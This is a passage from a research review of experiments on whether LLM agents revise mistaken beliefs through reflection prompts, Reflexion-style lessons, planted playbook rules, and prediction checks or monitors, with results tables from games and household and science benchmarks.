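|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 40.4 → 37.4 | 17.2 → 16.4 | 0.2 → 0.9 | −0.15 → 0.05 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 34.2 → 31.5 | 16.5 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 | −0.20 → −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 41.0 → 34.6 | 18.8 → 20.1 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
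| Llama3.3-70B | 41.7 → 41.5 | 22.2 → 26.8 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 0.10 → 0.40 |

Reflection lowered every model's median score on the slot machine task, in which the agent should find the machine that pays better and stay with it. The written suggestions included advice to "avoid pulling the same machine too frequently without exploring the other option". This is false abandonment in an interactive task, since no rule change justified leaving the better machine. DeepSeek-R1-14B's score fell the most, and its three runs with reflection all scored well below its three runs without it.

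The same habit may be useful in rock-paper-scissors, where the agent has to work out which moves its opponent favours. Three of the four models improved with reflection, and all three of Llama3.3-70B's runs with it beat all three without it. But on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the agent moves disks between rods, the same model's median fell by half with reflection.

In an easier version of the puzzle with two disks, Mistral-Nemo-12B solved 2 percent of episodes without reflection and 20 percent with it, but random moves solved 32 percent. Reflection may therefore have helped partly by breaking up repetitive play. When the prompt also listed the legal moves, the success rates were 44 percent without reflection, 66 percent with it and 56 percent for random moves. In that case, reflection seems to have provided a benefit beyond random variation.

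### An agent that already checks its work

The models in the checklist and game experiments are old or small by current standards. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested a stronger agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding program Claude Code. They used FoamBench, a benchmark that gives the agent 110 descriptions of fluid-flow problems. For each one, the agent writes the simulation files, runs the simulation and fixes any errors. A case counts as solved if the resulting flow is close enough to a reference solution.

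In one condition, the prompt also told the agent to reflect on its files and script before starting the solver. The agent solved 106 of the 110 cases with this instruction and 106 without it. Shi and Zhang suggest that the instruction is redundant because current models already reread and check their work.

The extra reflection could have added at most four successes, because the other 106 cases were already solved. It could have turned any of those 106 into failures, but the total did not fall. However, Shi and Zhang ran each condition only once, and equal totals don't show whether the same four cases failed each time.

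The baseline prompt also told the agent to compare its planned settings with a worked example, check that its files were consistent, and change strategy if the same error occurred three times. The result therefore shows that adding another request to reflect to these specific checks didn't help, but the agent might still do worse with no instructions to check its work.

### Shared errors or redundant reviews?

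One explanation for these weak results is that the same model does the work and critiques it, so the critique reflects the same misconceptions. Another is that strong models already review their work, so prompting them to do so adds little.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them or because they don't look. Tsui planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models, none of them trained for extended reasoning, corrected errors in their own answers 64.5 percent less often, on average, than the same errors in the user's message. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 percent of the user's errors would correct about 28 percent of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89 percent.

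For planted errors, then, the models often had the knowledge they needed, and a very small prompt was enough to make them use it. But the models might never have made those errors themselves. When Tsui presented models' own errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent, even though they had no reason to defend them. This fits the explanation that author and critic share the same errors.

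In Huang's *ReFlect* experiments, using a different model as the critic worked no better than self-review. Every type of critic Huang tried accepted at least 76 percent of wrong answers. Huang concludes from the second-model result that shared errors don't explain these failures. That conclusion is too strong, because two models trained on similar text can have the same misconceptions, but the result does suggest that changing the critic is not enough.

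There is also good evidence that models review their work without being told to. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data. The typical example in ordinary datasets had none, while in two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. *Martingale Score* likewise concludes that training already provides most of what a critical-thinking prompt could add. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was the least entrenched of the models that paper tested.

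However, these unprompted reviews seldom correct anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. These reviews used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90 percent of them confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

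The two explanations are therefore compatible. A strong model may already review its work and still miss its mistakes, so a prompt for another review mostly repeats a failed check. Even telling a model which answers are wrong may not be enough. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write new trick questions, identified the ones that broke the rules, and asked the models to explain each failure and try again. In 97 of 120 cases, the new question had the same kind of fault as the old one, and reasoning models improved no more than the others. The average pass rate rose from 23 to 44 percent, but the researchers replaced only the questions that had failed, so the rate could not fall.

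New information helped the FoamBench agent much more than reflection did. The agent solved 89 of the 110 cases when Shi and Zhang withheld the simulation software's tutorials, and 106 when they made it read the relevant tutorial first.

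## Studies of agents that write down what they learn

Many agents write down lessons and reread them on later attempts, so a belief can outlast the attempt that produced it. In the chest example, an agent might end its tenth visit by writing "Use the key. If it jams, keep turning." On the eleventh visit, the lock is new, but the agent reads its note before trying it. It keeps turning the key, treats each failure as a jam, and may write the same advice again.

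None of the studies below compared a challenge prompt with plain revision of an agent's notes. The closest test was a small control in an experiment with planted rules, where a model was given more freedom to change its written instructions. The other studies show obstacles that a challenge prompt would have to overcome.

### How Reflexion carries a lesson forward

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another call to a language model. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt and any earlier lessons, then writes a short lesson on what went wrong and what to do instead. The program resets the task and adds the new lesson to the agent's next prompt, usually keeping only the last one to three lessons.

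Reflexion is the usual way for an agent to revise its notes without a challenge prompt. Its reflection prompt is about a failed attempt and doesn't single out any belief for doubt. The model doesn't change, so everything the agent learns is in the few sentences it writes.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug. Then it went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt at the task, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

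In the successful attempt, the agent again took the mug first, so the order had not been the problem. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, which the agent had observed, rather than the agent's explanation of the failure.

In the full ALFWorld test, the program prompted the agent to write a reflection when it repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that simply retried. The retrying agent had no memory of its earlier attempts, so remembering them might account for some of the gain. In another test, which separated the two effects using questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, writing a reflection added 8 percentage points beyond the benefit of seeing the previous attempt.

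Reflection also depended on good feedback. Shinn and colleagues tried four versions of the method with GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no tests or reflection | 60% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model couldn't detect when its program was already correct, and it made harmful edits. On an online shopping task, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

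ALFWorld returns to the same state after every reset, so a correct lesson stays correct. If the environment changed between attempts, something like a new lock could make a correct lesson wrong. The limit of three lessons gives some protection, because a wrong lesson drops out after three more failures unless the agent writes it again.

### Lessons that repeat the same mistake

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for agents that do keep writing the same lesson. They analysed existing logs of Reflexion runs on ALFWorld with the older model GPT-3.5-turbo. In 50 environments the agent had failed at least once and written a reflection. For each, they calculated

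> repetition rate = reflections that closely match an earlier one ÷ all reflections after the first

Two reflections match if a text comparison scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher out of 1. If an agent writes five reflections and three of them nearly copy earlier ones, its rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

In the 16 environments where the rate was 0.5 or higher, none of the 121 reflections named the task's object. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections there were about a tomato and a microwave, even though each attempt began with the correct task.

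Zero out of 121 is so extreme that the cause may simply be a mismatch between the game files and the logs. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each environment's game file. If the files and logs were numbered differently, every reflection would seem to be about the wrong task. The paper doesn't describe any check for this.

The repetition rate is also a limited warning sign, because repeating a correct lesson raises it too. The 16 environments took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others. But an agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself, so part of this difference comes from how repetition is measured.

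To improve the lessons, the researchers replaced open-ended self-diagnosis with facts that a program extracted from the log, listing actions that produced "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent kept repeating. The new prompt restates the task, lists these failures and includes an instruction to explain them without inventing an interpretation. The table compares this method with three others in the same 16 environments, with up to ten attempts in each.

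| Method | Environments solved | Reflections naming the correct object |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between attempts | 2 | none written |
| Self-diagnosis that must quote the failed step | 2 | not reported |
| Facts extracted from the log | 3 | 86% |
| Ordinary Reflexion with GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 100% |

The extracted facts also cut the average repetition rate from 0.64 to 0.10. Some of the rise in correct mentions is automatic, because the new prompt contains the task and asks for exact object names. The one environment that only this method solved is more informative. The agent followed the same mistaken search plan in its first three attempts. When it could see the failed actions, it looked for a different lamp and finished the task.

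Without memory, the agent solved two environments on the first attempt, while the original runs took 7 and 8 trials. Dixit and colleagues take this as evidence that the stored lessons were harmful in those two, and they attribute the 14 unsolved environments to the agent's limited ability. Their results make the second conclusion doubtful. They count the original runs as solving none of the 16 environments, yet they also list the trial on which each run succeeded. If those trial numbers are right, the original agent solved ten of the 14 within ten attempts while using the supposedly faulty lessons. Either the lessons helped in those cases or the new runs differed in some other way.

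On four programming problems where the agent's reflections were repetitive, the agent solved two using extracted facts, the same number as before. It failed one problem it had previously solved, and solved one it had previously failed on its first attempt, before writing any reflection.

GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections but still failed in 14 of the 16 environments. A challenge prompt that only made an agent notice when it had written down the wrong object would probably leave most of these tasks unsolved.

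### One failure becomes a ban

Agents sometimes draw too broad a lesson from a correct observation. In GemForge, one of the games in *Learn2Play Bench*, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. An agent running Claude Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt between episodes. The agent had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, which produced worthless slag. A later prompt included an instruction never to fuse second- or third-tier gems. This ruled out many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that works.

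An agent that obeys this ban, like the agent that avoids red doors, will never see the evidence against it. The case doesn't show how much the ban hurt the agent's score, because the score had already stopped rising two episodes before the ban appeared. In another run, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after one failed fusion. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan that scored 426, when the best possible score was 791.

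A challenge prompt could help here if it led the agent to ask how many fusions it had tried. The agent can answer that more easily if it still has the original record. *Learn2Play Bench* compares agents that keep complete histories of earlier episodes with agents that keep only Reflexion's lessons. The table gives average scores across 20 games, scaled so that each game's reference score is 100.

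| Model | No memory | Complete histories | Reflexion lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 48.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.5 | 37.3 | 34.4 |

Every model did better with lessons than with no memory, so the failures above are not typical of written reflection as a whole. Complete histories had a clear advantage with Kimi K3 and a smaller one with GPT-5 Mini. But measured by the best score reached in each game, Reflexion did better than complete histories with both Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini.

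### Deleting a false belief

The most direct evidence that a written belief can hold an agent back comes from an experiment that removed such a belief. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without an assigned task. Every hour, the program cleared each agent's context and reset the island, so only the agents' files carried over. The researchers then gave the agents one-hour tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower, and compared them with agents new to the island.

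Experience generally helped. On a task that involved getting objects onto the island's highest point, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for new agents. But two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any new agent's tower.

Agent 7 was one of the weakest builders. Its notes included the false claim that the "Place" command couldn't stack blocks reliably and that the agent should throw blocks into position instead. The researchers deleted every mention of this claim and compared five runs of the edited agent with five of the original. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

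Here a false belief did reduce performance, and the agent did better without it. But the researchers knew which claim was false. An agent responding to a challenge prompt would have to find that claim among many useful ones, and dropping a useful one can also reduce performance. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on making extra blocks by throwing a rock, it built two five-block towers, down from six.

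The agents already had standing instructions to "Periodically take a step back and revise" their files. Agent 7 kept its false belief for 30 hours under this general instruction, and the agents overall rarely deleted anything. Every agent in the deletion experiment had this instruction, so the experiment can't show what effect the instruction had.

Another agent corrected a false belief by acting. It had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, but while trying to reach the highest point, it tried again from higher up and succeeded. It then stacked blocks on the rock and climbed them. The agent was not prompted to question its belief, but it had a reason to try again because a movable rock would have solved its problem.

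### Wrong rules planted in the instructions

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests whether a model can find wrong rules planted in its notes. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short written playbook. He added three wrong rules to the playbook, which told the model to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and use unsuitable wording for navigation answers. The model ignored the navigation rule, but the other two reduced its overall accuracy from 79 to 53 percent.

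The same model then revised the playbook. It saw one failed question, its own response and the correct answer, then wrote a diagnosis and a new version. He counted a rule as neutralised if the revision fixed at least half of the failures that the rule caused. The navigation rule caused no failures, so it counted as neutralised only if the revision deleted its text. Revisions neutralised a rule in 44 percent of cases when the failed question came from the rule's own category, and in 16 percent when it came from another. Relevant evidence clearly helped, but most revisions based on it still failed to neutralise the wrong rule.

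The model's diagnoses suggest why. He examined 18 diagnoses of failures caused by a planted rule, and none described the rule as wrong. After rounding failures, the model usually wrote that it had applied the rule where it wasn't needed. It then limited rounding to questions that ask for it, which solved the problem. After counting failures, it often wrote that it had failed to follow the rule, when it had in fact followed it by answering "five" instead of the correct "5". None of the 12 revisions after counting failures made the rule harmless, and two stated it more firmly.

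The original prompt had an instruction to keep the playbook's rules on answer format, which might have protected the counting rule. So he repeated the revision for 15 failures with a prompt that protected only the final "Answer:" line. Under the new prompt, any other rule "may be changed or removed if it conflicts with the correct answer".

| Planted rule | Accuracy on its questions, without → with the rule | Neutralised, original prompt | Neutralised, permissive prompt |
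|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest ten | 80% → 27% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Write counts in words | 90% → 0% | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Permission to drop a rule made little difference, although 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a challenge prompt, but it isn't a close test, because the permissive prompt lets the model drop a rule without telling it to look for reasons to. Both prompts also include the question of "which part of the playbook, if any, contributed" to the failure, which is already a mild challenge. No version left that question out, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

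When a playbook had no planted rules, the model's revisions after seeing one failure lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points, and only 4 of 27 improved it. Much of the loss came from rewriting a useful line about the length and format of answers. In a second study by He, the model could not edit that line, and accuracy fell by an average of 1 point or less. The two studies also differed in other ways.

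The second study suggests that a prompt should name the belief to question. It divided the playbook into sections and planted only the rounding rule, in an otherwise empty arithmetic section. After Qwen3-4B saw an unrelated failure, revising the whole playbook corrected 8 percent of its wrong answers to new questions affected by the rule, while revising only the arithmetic section corrected 65 percent. But because that section contained only the rule, almost any rewrite was likely to disturb it. An agent at the chest also doesn't know in advance which line of its notes to question.

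Repeated revision also removed the rounding rule without a challenge prompt. In each of eight rounds, the program showed Qwen3-4B a new failure and kept the revision only if accuracy on a separate set of questions didn't fall. Accuracy on unseen questions rose by 14.5 points with revisions of the whole playbook. Every revision had a reliable score, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment usually lacks.

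Both studies used small models, and the planted rules were instructions rather than beliefs the model had formed from experience. A model may have more reason to follow an instruction than to rely on its own earlier conclusion.

### Notes that agents do not use

Even a correct revision makes no difference if the agent ignores the note. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four kinds of agent use their stored experience by damaging it. Some of the experience was raw (full records of earlier successful attempts), and the rest was condensed into short lessons. The researchers emptied the lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant sentences or strings of symbols.

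Removing or replacing the raw records substantially reduced success on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually had little effect. In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons, removing them lowered success on website tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols barely lowered it. The pattern was the same with larger models, though on some question-answering tasks neither the records nor the lessons made much difference, probably because the models could already answer without them.

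These results are hard to reconcile with the improvement in Agent 7's towers, but the notes were very different. One of the lessons that Zhao and colleagues damaged was to look up an exact name when search results conflict, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Agent 7's note was a specific claim about a command that the model couldn't have known from training. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study may also have recognised the garbled text as useless. The closest test of whether correcting a false note changes behaviour would be to replace correct lessons with plausible false ones, which Zhao and colleagues did not do.

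Lessons sometimes misled agents working on websites. Among the shopping tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without lessons but failed with them, 45 percent of the failures came from lessons that distracted it from the user's goal. In another 32 percent, it relied on wrong assumptions about the page, and in 23 percent it jumped to a conclusion without checking. These percentages cover only the cases where lessons seemed to do harm, so they don't show how often lessons do harm.

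In an analysis of what influenced the models' output, condensed lessons had little weight and the current attempt had the most, especially in the later layers of the network. This could help an agent at the chest, because ten fresh failures might outweigh an old note about the key. But a corrected note might also have little effect once the agent is in the middle of a task. Zhao and colleagues suggest supplying lessons when the agent needs them, instead of always placing them at the start. That fits Engländer and colleagues' finding that their reminder worked best when it arrived just as the useful evidence appeared.

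## Experiments that make the agent test a belief instead of asking it to doubt

A required test is harder for an agent to ignore than a note or a reminder, because the reply format or the program around the agent makes the agent compare a belief with an observation. None of the experiments below includes a challenge prompt condition, so they allow only an indirect comparison between tests and challenge prompts. But most of them remove one component at a time, which helps show how much of the gain depends on the test.

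### Comparing what happened with what the agent expected

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang and colleagues use the term *belief inertia* for the household agents' failure to update on what they had just seen. They measure it from the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply to their yes-or-no questions. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history contains, so they subtract that bias:

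> lean towards "yes" = (score for "yes" − score for "no", with the history) − (the same difference without the history)

Suppose the agent has just seen a knife on the table, and the question is whether a knife is there. If "yes" scores 1 point below "no" with the history and 0.5 points above it without, the lean is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The agent leans toward "no", which is wrong. In a check on 100 cases, the measured beliefs matched the agent's next written thought more than 90 percent of the time. Long histories were not the main cause of inertia, since 95 percent of the cases of neglect remained when the researchers kept only the last two turns.

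In their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, the agent compares its estimate with the result and answers the question "Does this confirm or contradict your previous belief?" Its updated belief, a short description of the current situation, replaces the record of earlier observations.

That question makes the procedure partly a mild challenge prompt. Wang and colleagues also say the agent makes its estimate before processing the result, but in their formula and prompt, the agent already has the result when it writes the estimate. The estimate is therefore not a real forecast, because the agent could adjust it to fit what happened.

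The table gives success rates without and with the procedure on tasks in unfamiliar settings. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and VirtualHome, like ALFWorld, simulates household tasks.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, acting without reasoning | 42.3 → 47.6 | 7.2 → 12.8 | 46.0 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each action (ReAct) | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
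| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert examples | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The procedure gave the ReAct agent about 16 more successes across all 836 tasks, including those in familiar settings, a gain of 1.9 points. The small models gained far more when trained to use the procedure, but some of that gain comes from the shorter history. On ScienceWorld, a method that summarises the history without an estimate or comparison scored 64.9 percent. If that score comes from the same GRPO-trained model, as the matching figures suggest, summarising alone accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 52.8 to 70.8 percent.

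### How often agents state a revised belief

Estimate-Verify-Update makes the agent write down its belief at every step. Agents may rarely do this unprompted. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave GPT-5.5 an open research question about which crystal structures a simulation model favors, and why. One version of the agent planned, carried out the plan and then planned again. Over three runs, it spent 83 percent of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates.

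The zero means only that the agent never stated a revised belief; it may still have changed its mind. The comparison also favours Takahara and Mizoguchi's alternative, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, because changing a belief with one of the protocol's tools automatically counts as an update. They cite a larger analysis of agents doing scientific work, in which the agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of the records and revised refuted beliefs in only about a quarter of cases.

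Under the protocol, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and must attach evidence to change it. A program rejects a verdict of "supported" if the probability is below 0.8 and a verdict of "refuted" if it is above 0.2. One hypothesis about chemical ordering started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 after testing. But the agent chooses the new probability itself and certifies its own computational evidence, so a misreading can still go undetected.

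Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to good hypotheses or it didn't test them severely enough. An entrenched belief would probably start in this range, so the protocol hasn't yet been shown to overturn one. The experiment also didn't measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

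### Stopping a plan when a prediction fails

A program can check predictions more strictly if the agent writes its beliefs as code. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a small program that predicts the result of each action. Before relying on this program, the agent can replay every past action and list the wrong predictions. The agent then commits to a sequence of actions. If any result differs from the prediction, the system cancels the remaining actions and shows the agent the unexpected result.

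Zeng and colleagues removed the agent's components one at a time and tested it on the ten hardest public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players no rules. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The score combines levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to first-time human players.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
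| Without automated planning | 59.2% |
| Beliefs in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a failed prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the stop hurt performance the most. In that version, 58 percent of actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, but each worked only once. It took 42 more actions after the first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

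This version doesn't represent ordinary revision well, because an ordinary agent looks at each result before choosing its next action. The comparison shows that returning contrary evidence to the model promptly helps, but not that the model needed to be told to doubt.

Replaying the history protects beliefs that are still correct. In another game, an agent without this check revised its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. In the chest example, though, ten old successes with the key would count against a simple rule that the hammer opens the chest. To fit all the evidence, the agent would have to include the change of lock in its program.

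### Running an experiment before trusting a rule

The systems described so far check beliefs against the results of the agent's own actions. *EvoBelief*, by Wang and colleagues, also schedules actions specifically to test a belief. The agent predicts the result of an action, and if the prediction fails, the system proposes one or more hypotheses. It may also propose one when an unknown would affect the next decision. Before running the experiment, the system fixes which results would support or refute each hypothesis.

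The agent can't validate a hypothesis with the same result that suggested it. In most of the environments, a rule needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects before it can guide a prediction or plan. If the rule later fails, it is narrowed, suspended or retired. Ordinary code enforces these requirements, so the model's own claim that a belief has passed isn't enough.

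The experiment in which the working key changes after episode 20 takes place in a grid world called MiniGrid, where the agent has 24 moves to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. The blue key works before the switch and the green key works after it. A red key matches the door's color but never works. The table gives success rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after the switch. The baseline closest to plain revision is WorldEvolver, an existing system that updates its memory when its predictions fail. The other baseline learns no rules that carry over between episodes.

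| Version of the game | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Key only unlocks the door, which then needs opening empty-handed | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| No extra conditions | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

In the first version, EvoBelief did better after the switch partly because only the key changed, and the rule it had already learned for lifting the box still held. The researchers used the runs in the first two rows while developing the system. On new runs of those two versions, EvoBelief's success rate was 63 percent before the switch and 76 percent after it, and the baseline with no learned rules solved about 1 percent overall.

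One run shows how an escape happened. The rule about the blue key failed at the start of episodes 21 and 22, and the system discarded the old evidence for it. In episode 26, an experiment validated a new rule for the green key, which guided the agent's remaining plans.

Wang and colleagues also disabled parts of the system. The upper rows come from the development runs and the lower rows from a separate set.

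| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete system, development runs | 79.2% |
| No active experiments | 0.4% |
| Complete system, separate runs | 69.6% |
| Rules learned but never used in plans | 57.1% |
| Rules used after a single supporting result | 68.3% |

Without experiments, the agent almost never succeeded. Experiments correct beliefs, but they also move the agent around the room and make it try unusual actions. When the system learned rules but never acted on them, the agent still succeeded 57 percent of the time. In one such episode, 12 of the agent's 14 moves were part of experiments, during which it collected the working key, opened the door and closed it again from the far side. Much of the success therefore came from the experimental actions themselves, and a smaller part from using the rules they had validated.

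Requiring more than one supporting result made almost no difference. Unlike the chest, this world has no randomness, so one clear result is usually enough. Wang and colleagues say that random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

These experiments helped, whereas the forced probing in AdaExploreBench did not, likely because EvoBelief runs an experiment only when the result could change the agent's next action and no validated rule already answers the question. Sometimes dedicated experiments aren't needed. In ALFWorld, EvoBelief relied entirely on the results of ordinary actions, and Haiku's success rate still rose from 43 percent with no learned rules to 66 percent.

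*Ask the World Before Acting* chooses what to test by giving each belief a priority, which is the sum of four numbers: its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since it was last checked and the agent's uncertainty about it. The agent checks the belief with the highest priority if that priority passes a threshold and it has checks left. Each check takes one step and replaces the agent's belief with the true value. The agent can't misread the result, so checking a wrong belief always corrects it, at least for that moment. At the chest, a check like this would be like asking the game which tool works.

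### A Blicket test whose rule changes

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule change to the Blicket test without telling the agent. At first, two of five objects together switch on the machine. The rule changes after the agent has switched it on a set number of times. In the hardest version, the machine then needs three particular objects, none of them from the original pair. The agent has up to 75 actions and can answer at any time.

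The main series had 1,085 trials and compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base agent received only the task. The staged agent also worked in stages, testing single objects, then testing combinations, then reflecting on the evidence and finally verifying its answer. The monitored agent had the same stages and four monitors that could add more stages. The table breaks down the results of the hardest version, with 50 trials per agent.

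| What happened | Base | Staged | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Never switched the machine on again after the change (wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Switched it on again, then answered correctly | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Switched it on again, then failed | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The claim that the stages account for 94 percent of the accuracy gain applies only to the third and fourth rows. In those trials, accuracy was 73.3 percent for the base agent, 93.9 percent for the staged agent and 95.3 percent for the monitored agent, so the stages added 20.6 of the 22.0 points gained. Over all the trials, the stages lowered accuracy by 2 points and the monitors raised it by 22.

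The stages helped the agent find the new rule. In all eight of its errors in the fourth row, the base agent named all five objects. It no longer believed the old rule, but it hadn't worked out which objects mattered. Unlike an instruction to doubt, an instruction to test combinations addresses that problem.

The monitors mainly prevented early commitment. The staged agent explored enough to trigger the change in 94 percent of trials, but in 28 percent it then gave the old answer. The monitors cut this to 6 percent. Alderete and colleagues say that these agents answered before they saw any evidence of the change. But they sort trials by the number of successful activations, so this group could also include agents with an entrenched belief, who saw the old pair fail and still gave it as their answer. The published counts don't separate the two kinds of agent.

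The monitor for rule changes also gives the agent much more help than a challenge prompt would. After at least ten steps, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the latest messages and rates how strongly they suggest that a reliable rule has stopped working. If the rating is 6 or more out of 10, the agent receives a message that includes "The causal rule appears to have changed" and gains a new stage with instructions to retest the objects. This is a strong hint, because it gives the agent the right hypothesis and a way to investigate it. Singh and colleagues similarly found that agents recovered most of their lost performance when the instructions described the change.

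The advantage was much smaller when the new rule was easy. In 110 trials per agent where a single object worked after the change, accuracy was 87 percent for the base agent, 77 percent for the staged agent and 89 percent for the monitored agent. In another condition, the rule stayed the same but the correct objects worked only 70 percent of the time. The base and staged agents each scored 77 percent, and the monitored agent scored 73 percent. The monitor for random results fired in 77 percent of those trials, but detecting that the machine was unreliable didn't help the agent identify the objects.

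### Written assumptions with automatic checks

The Blicket monitors worked partly because their designers knew what kinds of change to look for. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write their own checks before anything changed. The agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing arcade games, managing a simulated online service and compiling a daily report. The researchers instructed them to state the assumptions behind each rule and write code to check each one at every step.

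The finished programs then ran without a language model. An assumption counted as broken if the evidence had contradicted it at least three times and had contradicted it more often than confirmed it. The researchers changed the environments while keeping the task possible, and counted a program as failing if it scored less than half its normal score. They compared the checks with a simple outcome rule, which raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number. The results are for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

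| Task | Failures | Caught by the agent's checks | Caught by the outcome rule | False alarms from the agent's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 48% | 93% | 21% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 45% | 91% | 0% |
| Online service | 25 | 36% | 92% | 0% |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 28 | 11% | not available | 0% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 100% | 75% | 10% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged episodes in which the checks raised an alarm. It was at most 5 percent for the outcome rule. The Seaquest checks missed half the failures and raised an alarm in a fifth of the episodes where nothing had changed. In one of the two program formats with checks, a broken assumption also switches off the rules that depend on it, so a false alarm can make the program drop a rule that still works, much like a false abandonment.

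A check can miss a complete failure. In the game Seaquest, the player rescues divers with a submarine, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the number of rescues fell to zero and the check never ran. As with the red door, the agent kept its belief because it never encountered the situation that would test it.

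Codex missed far fewer failures when Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that a failed check was the only thing that would call the agent back to repair its program. Under changes written by sessions that had not seen the programs, the share of missed Seaquest failures fell from 69 to 6 percent, with false alarms in 10 percent of unchanged episodes. All 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the earlier programs had done. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70 percent of the failures. In AppWorld, the share of missed failures fell from 95 percent to zero. The same paragraph did not help three open models, which still missed 84 to 100 percent of their AppWorld failures.

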